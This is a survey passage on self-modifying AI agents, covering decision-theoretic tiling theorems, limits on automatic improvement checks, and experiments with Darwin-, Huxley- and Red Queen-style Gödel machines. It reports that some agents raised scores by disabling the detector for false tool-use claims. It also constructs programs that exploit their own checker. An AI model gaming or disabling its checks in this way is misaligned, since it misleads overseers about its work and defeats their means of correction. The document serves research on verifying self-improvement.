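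Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this motive. A UDT agent pays the $10 because it chooses the response to its situation that its original beliefs favour. The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at the outset, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues' first theorem is that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes a rewrite, because another policy produces the same outward behaviour without one. The theorem assumes that rewards depend only on outward behaviour. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because agents would have a reason to change their code if the change itself were rewarded. This could happen, for example, if they faced a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

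The first theorem explains little about trust because UDT 1.1 makes every decision at once, so it avoids the Vingean problem of trusting a successor whose actions the parent can't foresee. Demski and colleagues therefore turned to the earlier version, UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability above 2/3, it presses red and may end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would gain from rewriting itself.

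The main theorem excludes cases like this with five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** A rewrite changes the agent's response to one observation, and cannot force a further rewrite.
- **Fairness.** Making a rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it and later acting as it would have required.
- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that the best later action, considered alone, is also the best one in combination with its present choice.
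- **Knowledge of the procedure.** The agent is certain that it will later follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know which action that will produce.
- **Faith in its own choice.** The agent expects the action it will choose to be worth at least as much as the best specific action it can evaluate now.

Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a rewrite to the best ordinary action. Suppose a dam controller can solder in a circuit tonight that will force it to open gate 1 if an alarm sounds tomorrow. By its present estimates, opening gate 1 would be worth 80 and opening gate 2 would be worth 70, and nothing else it does tonight matters. The proof then runs as follows:

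1. By fairness, soldering in gate 1 is worth the same as pretending to solder and then opening gate 1, which is 80.
2. No specific combination of actions is worth more than 80.
3. By faith in its own choice, the controller expects at least 80 from whatever action its maximising rule selects.
4. By coordination and knowledge of the procedure, it will take that action if it leaves its code alone.
5. Leaving its code alone is therefore worth at least 80, and soldering is no better.

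The conclusion allows ties, so a controller that considers a rewrite exactly as good as the alternative might still make it. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter found a similar risk in 2016. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they proved self-modification harmless for an agent that judges the future by its present utility function, but found that an agent that ignores the effects of self-modification might rewrite itself because it is indifferent to doing so.

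The argument depends most on step 3. If the controller fears that it will miscalculate tomorrow, it may expect only 75 from its own choice. Soldering in gate 1 is then worth 5 more, so the controller solders it in. To rule this out, the theorem requires the controller to know how good its choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move without knowing the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

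The assumption also permits overconfidence. If the controller expected 95 from its own choice, even though no available action is worth more than 80, it would be even less inclined to change its code. Every expected value in the theorem comes from the agent's own beliefs, so a badly mistaken agent can satisfy all five assumptions and keep its mistakes.

### Learning to trust one's own choices

A 2026 note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace the assumption of faith with learning. It appears on the website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student who lists a paper on cyclic ablation as a project. The author is therefore probably Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

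The first result concerns an agent that undervalues its future choice by some amount ε, which is 5 in the soldering example. The error passes through the rest of the proof without growing, so the agent prefers a rewrite by at most ε. The second result shows how experience can reduce the error. It uses a type of agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2023, which tests hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. If such an agent faces the same kind of decision again and again, its average error tends to zero:

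(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)/T → 0 as T grows.

The average error can approach zero even if errors of the same size never stop. Suppose the error is 5 on every round whose number is a perfect square and zero on all others. After 10,000 rounds there have been 100 errors, but the average is only 0.05. The agent may prefer to rewrite itself on any of the rounds with an error, and one bad rewrite can be permanent.

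The agent must also learn how its choices are related. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 if the agent does X the next day and 0.2 if it does Y, while action B is worth 0.8 if it does X and 0.1 if it does Y. A is better whatever the agent does the next day. But if the agent does Y whenever it chooses A and X whenever it chooses B, A yields 0.2 and B yields 0.8. Kapelko's main theorem excludes this case by assuming that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in the other. A weaker condition allows some connection between the choices, but the agent may then settle on a policy that is not the best overall.

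Kapelko's other solution is to have the agent commit itself to exploring. It tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely, and so learns the value of each, provided that average rewards stay the same. It doesn't have to try irreversible rewrites, because under the fairness assumption it can learn their value by pretending. But it does have to try ordinary actions, even dangerous ones. A dam controller that followed this rule would occasionally have to open every gate at once, which could flood the town below.

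Demski has relaxed a different assumption, made in *Understanding Trust*, that rewrites are a separate class of actions that always work as intended. The follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which is closer to how a physical machine might alter itself. In writing notes from 2025, Demski credited Garrabrant with the idea of having a UDT agent's separate decisions communicate. In a January 2026 post, *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski described the result as an incremental improvement.

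All these agents need realistic beliefs, and logical induction is a possible source, but it fits poorly with UDT. A UDT agent acts on its original beliefs, which for a logical inductor are close to arbitrary. UDT also needs a probability for each observation the agent might make. For an agent that learns by thinking, an "observation" is its entire list of current beliefs. A sentence that spells out this list is longer than any sentence on it, so the list doesn't include a probability for that sentence. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to assign probabilities to such sentences. Demski and Martín Soto worked out a version of UDT for inductors in 2023, but Demski and colleagues judged it not very good, and it produced no tiling theorem. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski counts the need to supply UDT with a prior from outside as a drawback of the theory.

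The probabilistic theorems get past the barrier that stopped the proof-based agent. A UDT 1.0 agent can leave its later decisions to a version of itself that reasons just as powerfully, without knowing what that version will do and without a countdown. But the 2025 theorem assumes that the agent already values its future choices correctly or too highly, which is much of what it means to trust a successor. Kapelko's note partly derives that confidence from experience, for an agent that can tolerate mistakes while it learns.

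Neither result covers the case that made the problem interesting in 2013, where an agent creates a successor that reasons better than it does. The rewrites in both results change a single response, not how the agent reasons. Kapelko's proof also assumes that the agent and its successor share one set of market prices. If the successor forms its own prices, the agent has to judge estimates from a different source, as the checker did with the coin. Kapelko lists that case as an open question.

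## Limits on any automatic check of improvement

The agents described so far judged rewrites by proof or by expected value. A test suite, a reward model or a second AI that reviews code could evaluate rewrites instead. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and four colleagues asked what any such check can guarantee, however it works.

Their model has a current program p, a proposed program q, and a score J that measures how good a program really is. Computing J may be impossible. The gate V is a program that always halts, and outputs 1 to accept q as a replacement for p or 0 to refuse it. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them:

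- Sound: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p).
- Complete: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A gate that refuses everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete.

### A program that is good only if refused

To show that no gate has both properties, Moser and colleagues used a very simple score. J(p) is 1 if p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise it is 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0, and let q be a program that does the following:

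1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate refuses q, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate refuses q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the gate is not complete. The program q needs access to its own code so that it can run the gate on that code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, by the kind of construction that lets a Gödel machine contain its own description.

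Engineers could patch the gate to judge q correctly. Since q runs the old gate, the patch would not change q's behaviour. But the patched gate is also a program, so the same construction produces another program that the patched gate misjudges.

The argument works for any score that depends only on what programs do, not on how their code is written, as long as one program can score higher than another. It is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed program p, "scores higher than p" is such a property. The newer proof adds an explicit example of a program that exploits its checker. A real agent might do something similar without seeing the gate's code, by learning from past decisions what the gate accepts.

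Searching for an improvement is no easier than judging one. Suppose a search program reads the code of a proposal generator and must return one of the generator's proposals that improves on p, if there is one. The generator can make its first proposal a program that outputs 0 if the search returns it and 1 otherwise, and make all its other proposals copies of p. If the search returns the first proposal, that proposal outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the search returns anything else, or nothing, the first proposal outputs 1 and the search has missed the only improvement.

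Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. If it halts on every sequence of tosses, there are only finitely many sequences to consider. An ordinary program could simulate them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept q if that is at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which cannot exist. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to find a program on which the gate fails, but such a program still exists.

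### What a proof gate misses

A proof gate that relies on a sound formal system never accepts a program that is not an improvement, but it is not complete.

The proof gate must miss infinitely many improvements. Let q be a program that outputs 1 immediately, and consider the programs p that either output 1 or run forever. Whenever p runs forever, q is better, but proving this requires proving that p never halts. If the formal system could prove this for every such p, a program could determine whether p halts by running p while listing all possible proofs. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this for every p, so some improvements have no proof. If there were only finitely many of these, engineers could add them as axioms, and the same contradiction would follow.

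With this score, only the old program is hard to judge. Once the gate has a proof that p scores 0, every better q has a simple proof, namely a record of q running and outputting 1. But if the goal is that something must never happen, the new program is also hard to judge.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must admit only programs that never open a safe. Running a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no finite run shows that the safe will stay shut. One program checks the even numbers in turn and opens the safe if it finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when the paper appeared in November 2026. Some rules are even harder to check, such as a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. No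 procedure can confirm every violation of that rule, because a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer.

Every sound rulebook, however long, fails to certify some safe program. One such program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot certify this program, because the program would then open the safe. The program therefore searches forever and is safe. It needs to contain only the rulebook and a short search routine, so a rulebook of a million bits fails to certify a safe program of about a million bits.

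Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs, which suggested that such failures come from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is reassuring if an agent's proposals resemble random programs, but less so if the agent has learned to write code that passes the gate.

Schmidhuber did not think Rice's theorem was a problem for his machine, which ignores any improvement it cannot prove. He argued that many machine-learning theorems concern properties that are trivial in Rice's sense, yet scientists find them far from trivial. He also considered the theorem's infinite domains irrelevant to a machine that experiences only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

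Schmidhuber is right that Rice's theorem does not prevent a proof about a particular rewrite, because it rules out only a method that works for every program. His appeal to a limited lifetime is less convincing. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every rule decidable, but also that a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. A Gödel machine cannot use its whole lifetime to find out how a rewrite would perform over that lifetime, so it still needs a short proof.

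### Limits on time and proposals

Moser and colleagues showed that a gate can have both properties if the score itself has a time limit. Let the bounded score J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The search program considers at most B proposals and allows the generator a fixed number of steps to produce each one. It simulates p, then each proposal, and returns the first proposal with a higher bounded score than p. If every proposal arrives in time, the search finds an improvement in J_T whenever the proposals include one, and it returns only improvements. If T and the generation limit are both one million steps and B is 100, the search simulates at most 201 million steps.

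The program that is good only if refused cannot make this search fail. To compute the search's decision, the program would have to run the search, which simulates programs for up to T steps. The program would therefore exceed its own time limit and score 0.

The method also works for an agent that interacts with its surroundings, if the number of steps is fixed and a program can calculate all the probabilities and rewards exactly. But the amount of computation may be enormous. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, the gate may have to check 10^20 histories.

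### A rising score and a falling one

A gate can judge the bounded score perfectly while the true score falls. Suppose an agent has six tasks. Its true score is the number it eventually solves, and its bounded score is the number it solves within T steps. At first it solves all six, but each takes slightly longer than the limit. Each update then makes one task fast and breaks another:

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Bounded score | True score |
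|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each raises the bounded score by 1. The example involves no self-reference or attempt to deceive the gate. If late answers are useless, the agent has improved and the bounded score is the right one to use, but if late answers are as good as fast ones, the agent has lost half its ability in three steps.

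Requiring a proof of improvement would not prevent this if the proof were about the wrong score. A proof gate for the bounded score would accept the same three updates, since each provably raises it, while a sound proof gate for the true score would reject them all. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss here after the first update. It is an open question how fast such drift can grow when an agent adapts to the schedule of these checks.

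### Learning from limited data

Another limit arises when an agent judges rewrites on a finite set of examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider an agent that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, even random ones, on 20 different numbers. An agent that keeps raising the degree to improve its fit may therefore classify all its examples correctly without being able to classify new numbers.

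The capacity, or VC dimension, of a family of prediction rules is the largest number of examples for which the family can fit every possible labelling. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent can learn reliably from enough data, whatever the data's distribution, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the rules it could reach, taken together. Their model requires the agent to prove that a change would raise its immediate utility before making it, but this does not ensure such a limit, because a utility function that rewards capacity can lead the agent past any limit.

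One proposed test gate accepts a new rule under two conditions. The rule must belong to a family of limited capacity that the designers fixed in advance, and its error on separate validation data must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the old rule's. With a chosen high probability, every rule in the family has a measured error within ε of its true error. The measured difference between the old and new rules is then off by at most 2ε, so each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best possible is 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, it can make at most ten changes.

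The probability of a mistake applies to all the changes together because they share the same validation data, so this test gate avoids the compounding risk in the 0.999 calculation. But it controls only the average error, so a rule that fails disastrously in a rare case may still pass. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that no single error counts for more than a fixed amount, and that the agent cannot weaken the gate. An agent that acts in the world may change the situations it meets, which would break the first assumption.

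### Computability and introspection

An agent cannot overcome the limits of computation by rewriting itself. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, shows that if a program can carry out every revision using the agent's resources, it can also compute everything the revised agent decides. This remains true even if the agent rewrites the part of itself that makes the revisions. The result applies to exact, deterministic procedures and does not limit how much faster or more useful an agent can become.

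Lu also asks when an agent can stop consulting a teacher that is always right. Suppose the agent has to learn a rule that adds some of the last three binary digits of a number and gives 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The answers 0, 1 and 1 for the numbers 3, 5 and 6 fit both a rule that adds the last two digits and one that uses only the third from last, but these rules give different answers for the number 1. Asking about 1 instead of 6 would identify the rule, but only because the agent already knows that no other digits count.

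No program can work out a sufficient set of tests for every pair of programs, even if both always halt. For example, one might always answer 0, while the other answers 1 on input t if an unrelated computation stops within t steps, and 0 otherwise. If that computation stops, a sufficient test set must include an input large enough to show it.

Zhang and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to prove that no general procedure can recognise improvements, and they also avoid the problem by limiting the number of steps the program simulates. Their self-improving program needs full access to its own code, and its evaluation and editing routines must always halt. They found no evidence that current language models have such complete access to themselves.

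In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive a system's next rewrite. The theorem applies to systems that can run any computation and modify themselves without restriction. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep a safety certificate, but this is too broad. The operating system in Fallenstein and Kumar's example keeps its guarantee through many changes, given their set-theoretic assumptions, because it installs only versions that come with a suitable proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a loss of generality, but a designer may accept that loss.

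### What worst-case theorems leave open

Designers can restrict the language in which an agent writes its updates. If every loop must have a maximum number of repetitions set before it starts, every program halts, and a gate can find a program's output on input 0 by running it. The gate has to be written in a richer language, so no proposal can contain a copy of it. But the restriction does not settle what a program does on every input. A program in the restricted language can test whether a given even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and showing that it always outputs yes would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture.

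The theorems also do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because human judgement is not part of the program. This does not show that people would judge better. When the gate refuses the program that is good only if refused, a person could overrule the gate and get a better program. But people have the same difficulty with Goldbach's conjecture as machines do.

A gate can also offer a one-sided guarantee. Pérez-Acle's version is a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. The gatekeeper might have to admit only programs built from a few approved templates, and could then refuse any other program it cannot certify. A proof gate makes a similar trade-off, and how much it gives up depends on how many useful improvements have proofs that an agent can find. The theorems show that the gate will miss infinitely many useful improvements,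 but they don't show what fraction it will miss of those an agent is likely to propose.

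## Self-rewriting systems that have been built and tested

Building and running a proof gate is the most direct way to learn how many useful rewrites it would miss. Two groups set out to do this between 2011 and 2017. Both produced working software, but when they described their progress, in 2013 and 2019, neither had a machine that rewrote itself based on a proof. The agents that have since rewritten their own code in experiments mostly use a test gate instead.

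### Attempts to build a proof gate

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) began to turn Schmidhuber's design into software, and a second paper followed in 2012. The most complete part was a programming system called Sleight, which Bas Steunebrink described in MIRI's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). Sleight runs programs on a virtual machine, or simulated computer, that lets a program read and change its own variables, its own instructions and the record of which procedures it is currently running. A program can easily break itself this way, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

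Steunebrink also wanted the program to control when it inspects itself. A program that could change its code only at 2 a.m. each night would have full access to itself but no control over the timing. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption after each one, which gives a program about 50 million opportunities a second on an ordinary desktop computer.

Sleight could change any part of itself at almost any moment, but it could not yet prove that a change was worth making. A Gödel machine needs axioms that describe how each instruction changes its memory, and in October 2013 Steunebrink was still encoding Sleight's rules in a form that a program running on Sleight could use. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover itself and has limited resources. He also listed Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle.

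Steunebrink was not very optimistic that anyone could program an "ultimate algorithm", start it and wait. He thought people might have to test and correct an AI system as it grows, much as schools test children. He was also working on AERA, a system designed to grow in that way.

MIRI first built a simple world for such agents. *Botworld* (2014) is a grid of squares on which robots move, carry items, and inspect, destroy, build and reprogram one another. A robot's program is part of the world, so other robots can read or overwrite it. According to *Exploring Botworld*, the designers wanted concrete versions of situations that existing theories of AI handle badly, such as an agent that spreads itself over several machines, and had no plans to make Botworld more than an explanatory tool. It had no proof gate, but its exact rules later gave Kumar and Fallenstein a definite system to prove theorems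 about.

Fallenstein and Kumar's 2015 work focused on the proofs used in model polymorphism, the method in which each update uses up one large cardinal. Their software runs in HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and consists of about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. It handles two copies of the same logic, an outer one in which it constructs proofs and an inner one that those proofs are about. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the step from proof in the inner copy to truth outside it. Given a suitable statement φ and a large enough cardinal, the software proves "if φ is provable in the inner copy, then φ". It can do this even when φ is false, which is harmless as long as the inner copy has no proof of φ.

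Fallenstein wanted to write the software because theory alone might be a poor guide to where the engineering would be difficult. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important unexpected difficulty arose because HOL lets one symbol apply to many types of object. The symbol for a list, for example, covers both lists of numbers and lists of truth values, and the software has to give the right meaning to each version that a statement uses.

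The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* project, with a recommended grant of $36,750, next aimed to build a toy agent that would use these methods to reason about its own rewrites. In a talk with the same title, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) described the goal as a Botworld robot that could turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same design. "Safe" might mean, for instance, that another robot survives. By then they had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the suggester and checker, and part of a proof that the design was correct.

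Two difficulties had slowed them down. The first was that the agent has to run whatever suggester it is given, but nobody had yet verified a way for a program in their language, CakeML, to run new code received as data. They copied the suggester's text into the agent's program instead. Sewell, Myreen and colleagues later verified a way to do this in *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023), and called the work an extensive project. The second difficulty was the size of the proofs. Every proof from the suggester had to include a copy of Botworld's rules, the utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism, all restated in the inner logic. The time that the 2015 software needed grew faster than the number of definitions.

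Kumar and Fallenstein thought the agent was possible but would take about four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it depended on. The project had still not produced the agent when Kumar said in a Future of Life Institute article (2019) that the team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better sense of what a prototype would take.

These figures are for a toy robot in a world whose laws its designers wrote. A way around the Löbian obstacle already existed in theory, and the effort went into describing the world and the program precisely enough to prove anything about them. The estimate is of human labour in 2017, so it does not show how much work the same proof would take with better tools.

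One kind of program can already replace its own judge by proof. Fallenstein and Kumar mention Milawa, a theorem prover that will install a completely new proof checker if it receives a proof that the old checker could also have proved everything the new one can prove. In symbols, with a separate box for each checker, the requirement for every φ is:

□_new φ → □_old φ

This claim compares one kind of provability with another and never states that a provable sentence is true, so Löb's theorem does not prevent Milawa from proving it. A new checker can therefore be faster or more convenient, but it cannot prove anything that could not be proved before. Milawa's goal is also unusually easy to write down, because "no worse than before" is a purely mathematical statement for a checker. For a dam controller, the same statement would require a theory of how rivers behave.

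### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared in 2025, rewrites its own code without requiring a proof that each change is beneficial. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The agent rewrites only the scaffold. Its developers tested it on two sets of programming tasks: SWE-bench, which involves repairing faults reported in real software projects, and Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages.

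He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, describes the procedure and analyses the public records of six runs. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Choose a task that the parent failed, usually at random.
3. Have a language model read the record of the failure and propose a general improvement.
4. Have the parent edit its own code accordingly, which produces a child.
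5. Test the child on ten tasks, and on more if it does well enough.

The strongest agents also face a test of 200 SWE-bench tasks. If s is an agent's score and c is the number of children it already has, the chance of choosing it as a parent is proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 given to a childless agent that scores 20%. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be the next parent. A low-scoring agent can therefore still be chosen and have high-scoring descendants.

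The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. When the original agent made all the edits, so that better coding could not improve later rewrites, the best score was 39%. When the system kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent, the best score in 80 iterations was 23%.

Even the 200-task test has about an 82% chance of missing a fault that ruins one task in 1,000. When the developers set the system to reduce false claims about using tools, some agents improved their score by disabling the detector for such claims. A proof gate would prevent this only if the theorem were about the claims themselves, not the detector's output.

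### Whether agents learn from the failure they see

Each rewrite starts from one failed task, so a rising score might suggest that the agents diagnose and repair their faults. He tested this using the fact that the system picks the task at random. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves five of them. If the chosen task had no influence on the edit, the chance that it is among the five is 5/40, or 12.5%.

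He added up these chances for 145 rewrites and got 16.4 expected repairs, but the rewrites repaired the chosen task 12 times. The repair rate was 8.3% for the tasks that prompted the edits and 11.6% for the parents' other failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With this many rewrites, the test would have detected an advantage of eight percentage points 89% of the time, so a large effect is unlikely.

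The edits could still have been useful, because the system prompts for general improvements, and an edit that removes a cause shared by every failure would help the chosen task no more than the others. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. But out of 58 tasks, a typical rewrite fixed about seven that the parent had failed and broke about six that the parent had solved.

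He then simulated the runs with random edits that helped or harmed by chance and had no effect on average. With selection from the archive, the simulation's best score reached a median of 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Without the archive, the simulation reached 24%, compared with 23% in the real run. Because he took the size of the random effects from the same runs, the match shows only that selection could explain the gains by itself.

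In some settings, feedback can help a model fix a particular failure. In separate experiments by He, small language models revised their own instructions. Showing a model the failure it was meant to fix, rather than another of the same kind, raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points for one model. For a second model, the rise was seven points and not statistically significant. Even when an edit fixed the intended failure, it did not reliably improve results on new questions.

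The figure of seven repairs and six breakages suggests that a proof gate would reject the typical rewrite if it required every old ability to survive. If the gate required only a higher average, it would need a proof about how a language model performs on software tasks, and nobody has axioms from which to derive one. These experiments show that a search can make progress with edits whose value nobody could have proved, or even reliably predicted, in advance. None of them ran a proof gate on the same proposals, so they cannot show how many good rewrites it would have accepted.

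### Three variants

The Huxley–Gödel Machine (2025) chooses parents by the pooled success rate of each agent and all its descendants, instead of by the agent's own score. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks and its descendants solve 60 of 200, while agent B solves 25 of 50 and its descendants solve 120 of 200. A's own score is higher, but its pooled rate is 90/250, or 36%, compared with 145/250, or 58%, for B. The machine is therefore likely to choose B.

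Schmidhuber's utility function also credits a rewrite with everything that later rewrites will achieve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that perfect knowledge of the descendants' success would suffice to implement a Gödel machine under a fixed measure. The Huxley machine can only estimate that success from the descendants tested so far, and a new agent has no descendants to estimate from.

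Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, give its reported score as 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, though with a different language model from the Darwin machine's. They also tested its selection rule in their own system, on tasks not used in the search. With GPT-4o, the score on a set of short programming problems rose from 81.2% to 85.1%. Picking the best of 96 early edits gave 82.8%, so the more elaborate search added about two points.

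*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the editor's input so that it can compare an agent's records on two tasks, or the records of two agents from different lines on the same task. This can help narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose one failed task depends on searching, editing, testing and formatting, and another depends on searching, testing, planning and reading. Either failure alone has four possible causes. If a single fault caused both, it must be in searching or testing, and a random guess is right half the time instead of a quarter.

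This system raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the language model. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with another model, so the improvements were not specific to the first model. Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons make a successful repair more likely, but they assume that the comparisons reveal real faults.

Iacob and colleagues' own system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, also lets the AI reviewer that grades the agents change. The search runs in stages. During each stage, the reviewer stays fixed while rival reviewers develop alongside the agents. At the end of the stage, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers are not comparable.

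On DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, the best agent passed 82.1% of the tasks held back from the search, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation. The agents also learned to write scientific papers, which have no answer key. A panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of the papers from the new system and 21.8% of those from the system with fixed evaluation. The strength of this second result as evidence depends on how reliable the AI judges are.

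Milawa requires a proof before replacing its judge. The Red Queen machine relies on measurement instead, so its new judge can be worse than the old one. If each judge's estimated score may be off by two percentage points, the new judge's true score can be up to four points below the old one's. The fixed examples limit this loss only for the kinds of work they contain.

### A statistical certificate

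If each rewrite faces a separate test with a 5% chance of passing a useless one, the chance that at least one useless rewrite has passed is 87% after 40 of them. Wu and colleagues designed the Statistical Gödel Machine to prevent this. They set an error budget δ for the whole life of the system, and the kth test may use only a part α_k of it. A rewrite passes if the evidence for it is strong enough that a useless rewrite would pass with probability at most α_k.

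Suppose the total budget is 5% and each test gets half of what remains. The first test may pass a useless rewrite with probability 2.5%, the second with probability 1.25%, the third with 0.625%, and so on. However many tests there are, the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that fails to improve the score is at most

2.5% + 1.25% + 0.625% + … = 5%.

The proof uses only the fact that the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so the tests need not be independent, and later proposals may depend on earlier results. Each test must be valid given everything that came before, which normally requires fresh data. A test uses up its share of the error budget even if it rejects the rewrite or the system abandons the test halfway.

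The cost of halving is that later tests need more and more evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a number of examples that is sufficient when the sample size is fixed in advance. If μ is the true improvement and β is the acceptable chance of missing it, the number is

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))².

The table applies this to a rewrite that improves the score by two percentage points, with a 90% chance of accepting it. It also includes one of Wu and colleagues' own schedules, α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)), whose terms add up to the same 5% but shrink more slowly.

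| Test | Allowed error, halving | Examples needed | Allowed error, slower schedule | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 59,000 | 2.5% | 59,000 |
| 10th | 0.005% | 109,000 | 0.045% | 92,000 |
| 100th | 4 × 10^(−30)% | 502,000 | 0.0005% | 126,000 |

Making the allowed error α_k extremely small adds relatively few examples, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of α_k. Small improvements increase the number more. Halving μ to one percentage point quadruples every figure in the table.

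Wu and colleagues tested the method on a numerical problem where they could calculate the true effect of every change. The program had to compute 36 integrals to a given accuracy, and each rewrite changed how finely it divided them up. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals at each of two accuracy settings. At one setting, a rule that adopted any change that looked better on eight examples accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of the runs, though some of these changes made no difference rather than doing harm. In a separate experiment with an image classifier, the system certified and adopted one new version, trained another from it, and rejected that one. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to test whether the error rate holds over a long series.

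The certificate is a compromise between a proof gate and an ordinary test gate. Like a proof gate, it relies on a theorem, but the theorem is about the testing procedure, not the rewrite. It certifies only a higher average score under fixed conditions, so it does not rule out rare disasters.

The theorem also requires that rewrites never alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining budget, so Wu and colleagues put these in a protected layer. Schmidhuber's machine, by contrast, may replace its own proof searcher. The protected layer rules out the simplest kind of gaming, in which an agent disables the test, but it also prevents the system from improving its evaluator without a separate argument that the new one is valid.

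### Rewrites that become unsafe later

A certificate can also become invalid when conditions outside the program change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that must check permissions before they act. Each series of rewrites began with a correct program, which a language model then edited repeatedly, often to make it more efficient. One natural optimization is to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the user's access token changes, which is safe under the original rules.

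After four rounds of edits, the experimenters changed the rules so that permission also depended on someone further up the chain, who could withdraw it without changing the token. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 now acted without permission, although all had passed every earlier test. The original programs still worked correctly because they checked permission every time. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted requests instead, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

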